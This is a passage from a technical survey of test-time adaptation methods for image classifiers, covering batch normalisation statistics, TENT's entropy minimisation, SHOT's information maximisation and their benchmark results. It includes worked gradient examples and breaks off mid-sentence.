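A car's detection system may process one frame at a time, which is the hardest case for batch statistics. In *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested several rules on a detector that locates vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions from camera images. The scores below use a combined detection measure, averaged over three severities, where higher is better.

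| Statistics | Fog | Motion blur | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored only | 0.480 | 0.333 | 0.321 |
| AdaBN | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.077 |
| Mixed, weights not learned | 0.418 | 0.356 | 0.263 |
| Mixed, weights learned | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.347 |

With a batch size of 1, AdaBN made the detector's performance collapse. Mixing in the stored statistics prevented this but helped only with motion blur. One possible reason is that, in Kimura's formula, the best mixing weight depends on how far the activations have moved, which varies across corruptions and layers.

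In the last row, each layer has its own weight, which Liao and colleagues adjust by gradient descent during the test. They have no labels, so they minimise prediction entropy plus a term that discourages extreme confidence, and they skip frames on which two versions of the model disagree. The learned weights shifted towards the stored statistics in layers near the input and towards the current frame's statistics in layers near the output. This is surprising because Benz and colleagues found that the early layers matter most, although a single frame on a large detector is a very different test from a batch of 32 small images.

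The later version, *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2026), revises the loss and reports a maximum improvement of about 10% over the unadapted detector, up from about 8%. Even with learned weights, adaptation can still lower the score on mild shifts. Under brightness changes, the 2024 method scored 0.484, slightly below the unadapted detector's 0.491.

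## TENT: minimising prediction entropy over the affine parameters

BN statistics adaptation leaves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as training set them. TENT, short for "test entropy", re-estimates the statistics in the same way and also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on the test images. Those images have no labels, so Wang and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as the loss. For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$, the prediction entropy is

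$$H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when every class is equally likely.

### The algorithm

TENT works on any trained classifier that outputs probabilities and allows gradients. Before the first batch, it discards the stored means and variances and freezes every parameter except the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of the normalisation layers. Each batch then goes through the same steps:

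1. In the forward pass, each batch normalisation layer computes the mean and variance of the current batch, standardises with them, and applies the current $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
2. The network outputs class probabilities, which are its final predictions for this batch.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of the batch's average entropy, $L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_n H(p_n)$, for every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
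4. The optimiser takes one step downhill, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}.$$

TENT normalises the next batch with that batch's own mean and variance, then applies the updated $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Changes to the affine parameters therefore accumulate over the stream, but the statistics do not. The diagram of the update in the TENT paper has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The printed update would raise the entropy, whereas the text describes minimising it.

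On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025. On the smaller datasets they used Adam, which scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. They stayed close to the source model's training settings, but reduced the batch size to save memory and lowered the learning rate by the same factor. They also shuffled the images, so a typical batch contained many classes. With batches of 64, the 50,000 images for one corruption at one severity take 782 steps.

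### The gradient of the entropy

The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities, $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_c e^{z_c}$. Its derivative is $\partial p_c/\partial z_j=p_c(\mathbb{1}[c=j]-p_j)$, where $\mathbb{1}[c=j]$ is 1 if $c=j$ and 0 otherwise. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, work through the rest of the derivation:

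$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}&=-\sum_c(\log p_c+1)\,p_c\,(\mathbb{1}[c=j]-p_j)\\
&=-p_j(\log p_j+1)+p_j\sum_c p_c(\log p_c+1)\\
&=-p_j(\log p_j+H).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line follows because the sum in the second line equals $1-H$. A gradient descent step raises the logit of class $j$ when this gradient is negative, which happens when $p_j>e^{-H}$.

If a model assigns an image class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the prediction's entropy is 0.802, using natural logarithms. The last column shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 taken directly on the logits.

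| Class | Probability | $\log p_j+H$ | Gradient | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.445 | −0.312 | 0.789 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.808 | 0.162 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.501 | 0.150 | 0.071 |

The entropy falls to 0.651, and the model now gives more probability to the class it already ranked first. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that an entropy step on the logits always raises the top class the most. If class 2 is the right answer here, the step makes the mistake harder to undo. Huang and colleagues found that such cases are common in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. On images with severe frost, the true class was only just behind the predicted class in a substantial share of CLIP's errors.

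The gradient approaches zero as predictions become very confident. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, the top logit's gradient shrinks from −0.312 to −0.052, and with 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005 it is −0.008. The gradient is also zero when all classes are equally likely. With only two classes, it is largest when the top class has a probability of about 0.82, so images with moderately confident predictions have the most influence on the update.

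*Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) treats the small entropy gradient of confident predictions as a weakness, because late in adaptation most predictions are confident and contribute little. It proposes a likelihood-ratio loss whose gradient has the same size at any confidence. This loss has no lower bound, so the model needs another limit on how far its logits can grow. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) also gives confident images more weight than entropy minimisation does, and reports that its method is less sensitive to the learning rate.

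### From the logits to γ and β

Backpropagation carries these gradients back through the network. For channel $k$ of some layer, let $\delta_{n,i,j}=\partial L/\partial y_{n,k,i,j}$ be the effect on the average entropy of slightly raising the channel's output for image $n$ at location $(i,j)$. Since the layer computes $y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_k}=\sum_{n,i,j}\delta_{n,i,j}\,\hat{x}_{n,k,i,j},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_k}=\sum_{n,i,j}\delta_{n,i,j}.$$

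The values of $\delta$ combine the logit gradients with the effects of all the layers in between. They also include the effects of images on one another, because every later batch normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from the whole batch.

In a simple example, a channel has one value per image and adds directly to the logit of class 1. A batch holds two images, so their standardised values are 1 and −1. The first image has the probabilities in the table, and its gradient for the class 1 logit is −0.312. The second has probabilities of 0.2 for class 1, 0.7 for class 2 and 0.1 for class 3, which give a gradient of 0.162 for the same logit. The gradient for $\gamma$ is the average of $-0.312\times 1$ and $0.162\times(-1)$, which is −0.237. The gradient for $\beta$ is the average of −0.312 and 0.162, which is −0.075. At the ImageNet learning rate, and ignoring momentum, one step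 raises $\gamma$ by 0.00006 and $\beta$ by 0.00002. The change in $\beta$ raises the class 1 logit for every image. The change in $\gamma$ raises it where the channel is above its average and lowers it where the channel is below. If both predictions were almost certain, the gradients would be close to zero and the parameters would hardly move.

### How much of the network TENT adapts

A ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalisation layers, and counting their channels gives the size of the part that TENT trains.

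| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 |
| Stage 1, 3 blocks | 1,408 |
| Stage 2, 4 blocks | 3,584 |
| Stage 3, 6 blocks | 10,240 |
| Stage 4, 3 blocks | 11,264 |
| Total | 26,560 |

TENT adapts one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$ per channel, a total of 53,120 parameters, or about 0.2% of the network's 25.6 million. Wang and colleagues chose to adapt so few parameters for stability. A deployed model's trained weights are its only remaining record of the source data, and unsupervised updates to all of them could destroy that record.

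A small share of the parameters can still change a network's behaviour a great deal. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the other weights of a network at their random starting values and trained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, with labels. A 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and an 866-layer one reached 82%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in each channel gave at most 56%. Training $\gamma$ works partly because it can switch a channel off; between a quarter and a half of the channels ended with a $\gamma$ close to zero. These networks learned from labels, so the experiment shows how much the affine parameters can express, but not whether minimising entropy will move them in a useful direction.

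### Why lower entropy might mean fewer errors

Wang and colleagues support the objective with two observations. On CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the classification loss. These are correlations across images and do not show that lowering entropy will lower error. After adaptation, both entropy and loss had fallen in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

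Prediction entropy does not depend on which class is right. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out that, with two classes, a probability of 0.9 for the first has the same entropy as a probability of 0.9 for the second. Two models that give opposite answers with equal confidence therefore have the same TENT loss. To work, TENT has to rely on the starting model, whose features already separate the classes to some extent.

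Learning from confident, mostly correct predictions may help the model classify other images, but this probably explains only part of TENT's gain. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They removed every image that the model initially classified correctly, ran TENT on the rest, and measured accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, it rose by 7.9 points. The model started at about 45% accuracy, far above the 28% of an unadapted ResNet-50 on this corruption, so it was probably using batch statistics already. If so, the gains came from the entropy steps.

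Press and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which entropy minimisation pulls the images into tighter clusters in the network's final feature space. This helps as long as the clusters stay close to where clean training images of the same class lie. They followed adaptation for 50,000 steps on several corruption benchmarks. The images became better clustered in over 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and after it had begun to fall. But the clusters hardly moved at first and later drifted away from the clean images. In the later phase, accuracy dropped more the further they drifted, with a correlation of −0.79.

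Clustering can explain how misclassified images are useful. Dogs that the model calls wolves still form a cluster, and a change that tightens this cluster may also help the model separate other dogs from other wolves. Clustering also suggests that the method should fail when the clusters of different classes have merged, because tightening a merged cluster makes the error permanent. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, argues that the shift itself can merge these clusters before adaptation starts.

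### One image, one batch and the constant answer

With a single image, the loss has a trivial solution. Assigning all the probability to the class that is already most likely reduces the entropy to zero without changing the prediction. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for all the images in a batch. A change to these parameters then has to lower the average entropy of the batch, and TENT cannot sharpen each prediction separately.

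Sharing rules out separate solutions for separate images, but it leaves a common one. A large enough change to the $\beta$ of channels that favour one class would make the network give that class for every image, with an average entropy near zero. Nothing in the loss penalises this. Kang and Guo show how the constant answer takes hold once all the images in a batch have the same top class $k$. The average probability of that class, $\bar{p}_k$, then satisfies

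$$\bar{p}_k\ge e^{-L}.$$

If class $k$ is the top class for every image in a batch, it has at least 61% of the batch's probability when the average entropy is 0.5, and at least 90% when it is 0.1. Entropy-minimising steps on the logits favour the top class, so class $k$ tends to stay on top as the loss falls. This argument is weaker for TENT, which cannot move each image's logits freely, and a shuffled batch of many classes rarely starts with the same top class for every image. Severe corruption can bring a model closer to that state. In vision-language models such as CLIP, it makes the features of different images more alike, and Kang and Guo saw collapse under entropy minimisation in nearly all of the seven models they tested. SHOT, also from 2020, counters collapse with a diversity term that rewards predictions spread over many classes. The later methods EATA and SAR filter the images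 they learn from to keep the updates stable.

With batches of one image, sharing the affine parameters across images gives no protection within the batch. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) reports that TENT then collapses and does worse than the unadapted model, even though its loss reaches the minimum. Batch statistics from one image are also poor, so this setting combines two problems. Adapting to single images did help in a task where every pixel needs a label. Wang and colleagues adapted a street-scene model, trained on video-game images, to one real photograph at a time, using the pixels as the batch. Ten steps per photograph raised the model's overlap with the true regions from 28.8% to 36.4%.

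### Results on corrupted images

The CIFAR results are errors at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Adaptation was offline, with one pass over the test images.

| Method | Uses source data | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | no | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | yes | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| Self-supervised domain adaptation | yes | 16.7 | 47.0 |
| Test-time training | yes | 17.5 | 45.0 |
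| BN statistics only | no | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | no | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| TENT | no | 14.3 | 37.3 |

TENT has the lowest error of the methods compared on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, including those that train on source and target data together. Most of the improvement comes from the batch statistics, however. On CIFAR-10-C, they account for 23.5 points of the 26.5-point drop in error, and the entropy steps account for the other 3. On CIFAR-100-C, the entropy steps reduce error by a further 5.3 points.

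On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, BN statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, while TENT gave 44.0% online and 42.3% offline. The best robust training method in the comparison, which used adversarial noise and stylised images, gave 47.4%. Wang and colleagues describe TENT's gain over BN statistics as an 18% relative improvement, but the reported errors work out to 12% online and 15% offline. The error on clean images did not rise.

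The entropy steps also helped three quite different networks on CIFAR-100-C, two built on self-attention and one that computes its output by solving an equation. With the settings unchanged, each gained about 3 points over BN statistics alone. The entropy steps add one backward pass per image. *Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CLIP model took 5 minutes 27 seconds to process 150,000 images without adaptation and 9 minutes 27 seconds with TENT.

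The changes TENT learns carry over to new images with the same corruption. To check whether the model was only fitting the images it had seen, Wang and colleagues adapted it on corrupted CIFAR-100 training images, without labels, and then classified the test images. The error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% when the model adapted on the test images themselves, because the training set is larger. With sets of equal size, the two results differed by less than 0.1 points.

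### Ablations and label-trained features

Both the test-batch statistics and the affine updates matter in TENT. When Wang and colleagues kept the stored statistics and trained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, errors rose, in some cases to no better than BN statistics alone. Training only the last layer helped at first and then made the model worse. Training every parameter never improved on the unadapted model. They give no figures for these results, and their own paper contains an exception to the last one. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects must recognise real ones, TENT lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating everything except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%. The best choice of parameters therefore depends on the shift, and later comparisons of affine and full-network updates confirm that it also depends on the loss.

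Minimising entropy changes the features differently from re-estimating the statistics. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy CIFAR-100-C images with those of the clean originals, and with those of an "oracle" network whose $\gamma$ and $\beta$ had been trained on the target labels. Re-estimating the BN statistics moved the noisy features back towards the clean ones, while TENT moved them further from the clean features and closer to the oracle's. This suggests that processing noisy images as if they were clean is not the best way to classify them, although the evidence is a visual comparison for a single type of noise. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Press and colleagues that accuracy falls when features drift from those of clean images. Both can be true, because Press and colleagues measured where whole classes lie in the final layer, while Wang and colleagues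 looked at the features of separate layers.

### Which features entropy minimisation amplifies

Bao and colleagues derived how one step of entropy minimisation changes the scales in a simplified model with a single normalisation layer and two classes. The model multiplies an image's standardised features $v_1,\dots,v_d$ by a scale $w$, which corresponds to $\gamma$ and starts at 1, and adds a shift that starts at 0. It then compares the result with one fixed vector per class, $t_0$ and $t_1$, as CLIP does with its text descriptions.

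The difference between the two logits is $s=\sum_h (t_{1h}-t_{0h})\,w_h v_h$. With two classes, the entropy gradient from above simplifies to $\partial H/\partial s=-p_0p_1 s$. Applying the chain rule and averaging over the batch gives, for uncorrelated features,

$$w_h=1+\eta\,(t_{1h}-t_{0h})^2M_{hh},\qquad M_{hh}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_0p_1v_h^2\right].$$

Only relative scales matter for the prediction, so Bao and colleagues divide each $w_h$ by the sum of all of them and call the result the feature's importance:

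$$r_h=\frac{1+\eta\,(t_{1h}-t_{0h})^2M_{hh}}{d+\eta\sum_l (t_{1l}-t_{0l})^2M_{ll}}.$$

A feature gains importance if its product $(t_{1h}-t_{0h})^2M_{hh}$ is above average. The first factor is large when the classifier uses the feature to tell the classes apart. The second is large when the feature varies a lot across the images, with the most weight on images the model is unsure about. Neither factor depends on the true labels.

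Suppose two features, ear shape and brightness, both have $(t_{1h}-t_{0h})^2=4$, and $\eta=0.1$. If all the images share one kind of lighting, $M$ might be 0.2 for ear shape and only 0.05 for brightness. The scales become 1.08 and 1.02, so ear shape correctly gains importance. If the batch mixes dark and bright images, $M$ for brightness might rise to 0.25. Its scale is then 1.10, and the step amplifies a feature that doesn't help identify the class.

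The theorem covers one step in one layer, and it fits layer normalisation better than batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer that uses the current batch's statistics gives every channel a variance of 1, so the channels can differ in $M_{hh}$ only through the weights $p_0p_1$. Layer normalisation standardises within each image, so some features still vary more across images than others.

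Mixing corruptions did less harm in practice than the example might suggest. On streams that mixed all 15 corruptions, TENT raised the accuracy of CLIP models from 61.3% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 41.6% to 46.7% on ImageNet-C. These models use layer normalisation, so one mean and variance don't have to fit several corruptions. Bao and colleagues' method, Ramen, reached 72.7% and 49.2%. For each test image, it finds earlier images with similar features, takes equally many from each predicted class, and uses their stored gradients to make an entropy step. About 41% of the retrieved images had the same corruption as the test image, compared with 7% for a random choice, which agrees with the theorem's prediction that more uniform batches make better updates.

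### Where TENT fails

Whether TENT improves a digit classifier can depend on which dataset the model was trained on. With a model trained on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, TENT lowered the error on the handwritten digits of MNIST from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass and 8.2% after ten. With a model trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A domain adaptation method that also used the labelled source images reached 38.7% on the same task, so adaptation was difficult but possible. A model that has only seen plain handwritten digits may not separate the classes in photographs well enough for minimising entropy to help.

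Results for CLIP show a similar pattern within one benchmark. Huang and colleagues ran TENT on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using a mid-sized CLIP model with several text descriptions per class. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 26.7% to 27.6%. It fell from 13.0% to 7.2% under Gaussian noise and rose from 19.4% to 25.0% under contrast changes. A larger CLIP model with one description per class improved from 27.4% to 32.6% under Gaussian noise. A ResNet-50 is even less accurate than these models on such noise before adaptation, but new batch statistics recover much of the lost accuracy before the first entropy step. CLIP's layer normalisation has no stored statistics to replace, so the entropy steps start from the model's original predictions.

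Wang and colleagues also found no improvement from TENT on ImageNet-V2, where new batch statistics did not help either, or on CIFAR-10.1. Both are newly collected versions of the original test sets, and models make more errors on them, so some shift exists. Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested TENT on audio in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*. They turned recordings of spoken words into pictures of their frequencies and classified them with a ResNet-50. On the 30-word SpeechCommands dataset, TENT raised the error under all three noises they tried: dishwashing, an exercise bike and a running tap.

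### Replacing entropy with labelled synthetic corruptions

Entropy does not depend on which class is right, and one remedy is to train on labelled images that look like the test images. Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026) do this for smart glasses in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*. The glasses reduce each camera frame to a list of frequency strengths, at most 832 bytes, and send only that list to a paired phone or computer. On that device, a small classifier estimates which mixture of brightness change, blur, noise and digital distortion would produce such frequencies. The device then applies the estimated mixture to clean, labelled photographs it already holds, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends the changed parameters back to the glasses.

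Like TENT, the system trains the affine parameters, but it also trains the network's first block and uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The gradient of this loss with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=y]$. For the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, if class 2 is correct, the gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. A gradient descent step therefore raises the logit for class 2 and lowers the logit for class 1, the reverse of the entropy step.

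Corti and colleagues compared entropy and cross-entropy losses on 63 mixtures of ImageNet-C corruptions. Both versions received the same images with the true corruption and trained the same parameters. Cross-entropy improved all three small networks, while entropy gave a marked gain only on the convolutional one and was unstable on the two that use self-attention. On the simpler task of deciding whether a picture contains a person, entropy lowered accuracy from 65.3% without adaptation to 62.7%, while cross-entropy raised it to 74.4%. This is not quite a test of TENT as published, because the first block also changed and both losses used the same learning rate, but it isolates the effect of the objective better than most comparisons do.

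The full system, which has to identify the corruption, improved the convolutional network from 38.0% to 59.3%, close to the 60.9% reached when the true corruption was supplied. Unlike fully test-time adaptation, the method needs labelled source images and a list of corruptions drawn up in advance. The corruption classifier had been trained on all the mixtures used in the test. Under fog or motion blur, which are not on the list, the phone would train on the nearest known mixture, and Corti and colleagues expect that a poor match would leave the model worse than no adaptation. One round of adaptation for the person-detection model took about 85 seconds with a laptop and five minutes with a phone, and the wearer may have moved into different light by then.

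## SHOT: adapting the feature extractor under a frozen classifier

SHOT (source hypothesis transfer) also adapts a trained network without its training data, and papers often list it alongside TENT, but it updates more than the normalisation layers. In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. They freeze the classifier (the "hypothesis" in the name) and train the whole feature extractor on the target data, including the filter weights and the batch normalisation layers. In a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet, that means training about 23.5 million parameters, compared with 53,120 for TENT.

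SHOT is also an offline method that makes up to 15 passes over the complete target set, as Guha Majumdar and Saha describe. However, the benchmark *Tempora* (2026) lists SHOT-IM, a version without pseudo-labels, as an online method and runs it on batches of 64. Scores labelled "SHOT" can therefore come from quite different procedures.

### Training the source model

Liang and colleagues change the source model before any adaptation starts. They train it with label smoothing, which replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with

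$$q_k^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,q_k+\frac{\alpha}{K},\qquad \alpha=0.1,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With five classes, the correct one gets a target of 0.92 and each of the others gets 0.02. Smoothing encourages the features of each class to form a tight cluster, well separated from the rest.

SHOT also replaces the network's last layer with two new ones. The first, a bottleneck layer, reduces the features to 256 numbers and standardises them with batch normalisation, so source and target features reach the classifier with the same mean and variance. The second is the classifier. Each logit depends on the length of that class's weight vector and on the angle between the vector and the image's features. Weight normalisation gives all the vectors the same length, so no class gains an advantage from a longer one.

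On the artwork-to-clip-art task, batch normalisation in the bottleneck made the source model, before adaptation, more accurate on the target images. Label smoothing and weight normalisation sometimes made it less accurate, but the adapted model was most accurate with all three.

Someone who downloads a finished network can't make these changes without retraining it. Liang and colleagues did try SHOT on an off-the-shelf ImageNet ResNet-50, using photographs from the Caltech collection as the target. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 83.3%, about the same as a method that also used the ImageNet training images (83.2%). They left out the diversity term, as they do whenever the target contains only some of the original classes, so the result shows that part of SHOT works on an ordinary network but does not test the full loss.

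### Information maximisation

TENT's loss is the average prediction entropy. SHOT adds a diversity term, which depends on the average prediction $\hat{p}$ over the target data:

$$L_{\text{ent}}=-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\log p_k(x),\qquad L_{\text{div}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{p}_k\log\hat{p}_k,\qquad \hat{p}_k=\mathbb{E}_x\,[p_k(x)].$$

The diversity term is the negative entropy of the average prediction, so it is lowest when that average gives every class equal probability. Three cases with two classes show why the loss needs both terms.

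| Predictions | $L_{\text{ent}}$ | $L_{\text{div}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) for half, (0, 1) for half | 0 | $-\log 2$ | $-0.69$ |
| (0.5, 0.5) for every image | $\log 2$ | $-\log 2$ | 0 |

Entropy is the same for the collapsed model in the first row and the balanced one in the second, and the diversity term is the same for the balanced model and the undecided one in the third row. Their sum is low only when predictions are both confident and varied. This sum is the negative of the mutual information between the image and the predicted class, so minimising it is called information maximisation. SHOT-IM uses this loss alone. Like TENT, SHOT still depends on the source model's initial predictions being roughly right.

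The diversity term can reverse the direction of an entropy step. Differentiating the sum with respect to one image's logits, and leaving out the factor $1/m$ for a batch of $m$ images, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j\left[\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{\hat{p}_c}-\log\frac{p_j}{\hat{p}_j}\right].$$

The objective now depends on how an image's probability for a class compares with the batch average. Suppose the earlier image, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is in a batch whose average is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

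| Class | Image | Batch average | Gradient, entropy only | Gradient, with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.312 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.162 | −0.130 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.005 |

Gradient descent on the entropy alone raises the logit for class 1. With the diversity term, it raises the logit for class 2 instead, because this image is twice as likely to be class 2 as the average image is. This is a useful correction if the model has begun to predict class 1 for everything, but a mistake if 80% of the images really are class 1.

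### Centroid pseudo-labels

Information maximisation can still attach images to the wrong class. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from class 2 with the output [0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1], which the entropy term may push to [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The model's own top guess would be a poor pseudo-label here. SHOT therefore takes its pseudo-labels from the way the target images cluster:

1. Run every target image through the current network and store its features $g(x)$ and probabilities $p(x)$.
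2. Compute a centroid for each class, the average of all the features weighted by the probability of that class:

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_x p_k(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_x p_k(x)}.$$

3. Label each image with the class of its nearest centroid. Nearness is measured by cosine distance, which compares the directions of the feature vectors and ignores their lengths.
4. Recompute each centroid as the plain average of the images that now have its label, then label all the images again.

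The example image has a weight of 0.4 in the class 1 centroid and 0.3 in the class 2 centroid. It still gets the label 2 if its features point in nearly the same direction as those of confident class 2 images. Liang and colleagues found that recomputing the centroids once was enough. They repeat the whole procedure at the start of each epoch, or pass over the target data.

The full loss adds the cross-entropy on the pseudo-label $\hat{y}$:

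$$L=L_{\text{ent}}+L_{\text{div}}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log p_{\hat{y}}(x),$$

with $\beta=0.3$, or 0.1 for digits. For the example image, the entropy gradient is −0.201 for class 1 and −0.064 for class 2, so a descent step mainly favours class 1. The pseudo-label adds $0.3\times 0.4=0.12$ for class 1 and $0.3\times(0.3-1)=-0.21$ for class 2. The totals are −0.081 and −0.274, and the step now favours class 2. If the average prediction is uniform, the diversity term adds nothing.

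### What each part contributes

Liang and colleagues tested the parts of SHOT separately on three object recognition benchmarks. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, and VisDA-C involves adapting from images of rendered 3D models to photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
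| Entropy | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Entropy and diversity (SHOT-IM) | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| SHOT-IM with ordinary pseudo-labels | 87.5 | 70.3 | 82.9 |
| SHOT-IM with centroid pseudo-labels (SHOT) | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Centroid pseudo-labels only | 87.6 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

On Office-Home, minimising entropy alone cuts accuracy by almost 5 points. Adding the diversity term then raises it by 15 points, and the centroid pseudo-labels add a further 1.3. On VisDA-C, minimising entropy alone helps a lot, the diversity term adds 17 points, and centroid pseudo-labels are no better than ordinary ones. Centroid pseudo-labels also work well without the other two terms, so the effects of the three components partly overlap.

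The VisDA-C average hides large differences between classes. Accuracy on trucks rose from 8.0% to 58.2%, while accuracy on cars fell from 67.6% to 57.3%.

Wang and colleagues cut TENT's VisDA-C error from 45.6% to 39.6% by training more of the network, using SHOT's choice of parameters. This is close to the 36.7% that Liang and colleagues reached with entropy alone on a larger network, but far from full SHOT's 17.1%. Most of SHOT's advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from its loss function.

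### Results on corrupted images

Liang and colleagues did not test SHOT on corrupted images, but later benchmarks did. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), Yu, Sheng and colleagues, including Liang, ran SHOT on publicly available networks without its special source training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
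|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 53.6 | 18.2 |
| Batch statistics only | 79.0 | 63.9 | 31.7 |
| TENT, one pass | 79.8 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
| TENT, ten passes | 81.7 | 69.1 | 44.9 |
| SHOT | 80.8 | 69.9 | 45.1 |

SHOT beats one-pass TENT on all three benchmarks, but it also makes several passes over the data. With ten passes, TENT scores within a point of SHOT. Training hundreds of times as many parameters therefore brought almost no benefit on these convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues tuned every method on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions, so all the adapted scores may be slightly optimistic.

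SHOT's advantage was much larger on a vision transformer. It reached 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.2% for ten-pass TENT and 31.6% for the unadapted network. Most of the gap between SHOT and TENT comes from snow and frost, where TENT collapsed to 0.9% and 0.5% accuracy while SHOT reached 68.2% and 65.8%. Over the other 13 corruptions, SHOT averaged 64.0% and TENT 61.3%. This pattern is consistent with the diversity term preventing collapse, although the two methods also train different parameters.

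SHOT's gain varies between benchmarks. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) reports a mean error of 59.9% for SHOT on ImageNet-C, 8.6 points below AdaBN. In Yu and colleagues' results, SHOT led batch statistics by 13.4 points.

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) tested adaptation for phones and other small devices. Their networks adapt to a stored set of images, then classify new ones with everything fixed, including the batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, a 26-layer ResNet had 26.9% accuracy before adaptation. Adapting it on 8,192 images raised accuracy to about 74% with SHOT and about 46% with TENT. Danilowski and colleagues note that fixing the statistics lowers scores compared with other papers.

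SHOT needs a fairly large set of images, and it brought no real improvement with 64 or fewer. With 128, it reached 45.3% on the images it had adapted to but only 37.1% on the full test set, so scoring a method on its own adaptation images can exaggerate the gain. More data did not always help. On a vision transformer, SHOT's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when the adaptation set grew from 4,096 to 8,192 images, and Danilowski and colleagues did not establish why.

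SHOT also did worse than no adaptation when the adaptation set mixed many corruptions. Danilowski and colleagues attribute this to the centroids, which produce wrong pseudo-labels because images with different corruptions overlap in feature space. When they applied several corruptions to the same image, SHOT remained the best of the five methods they tested, but its accuracy dropped from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three.

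### The diversity term with affine parameters only

The diversity term can also be combined with TENT's small set of parameters. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi and colleagues train only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Their confidence loss, the soft likelihood ratio (SLR), is

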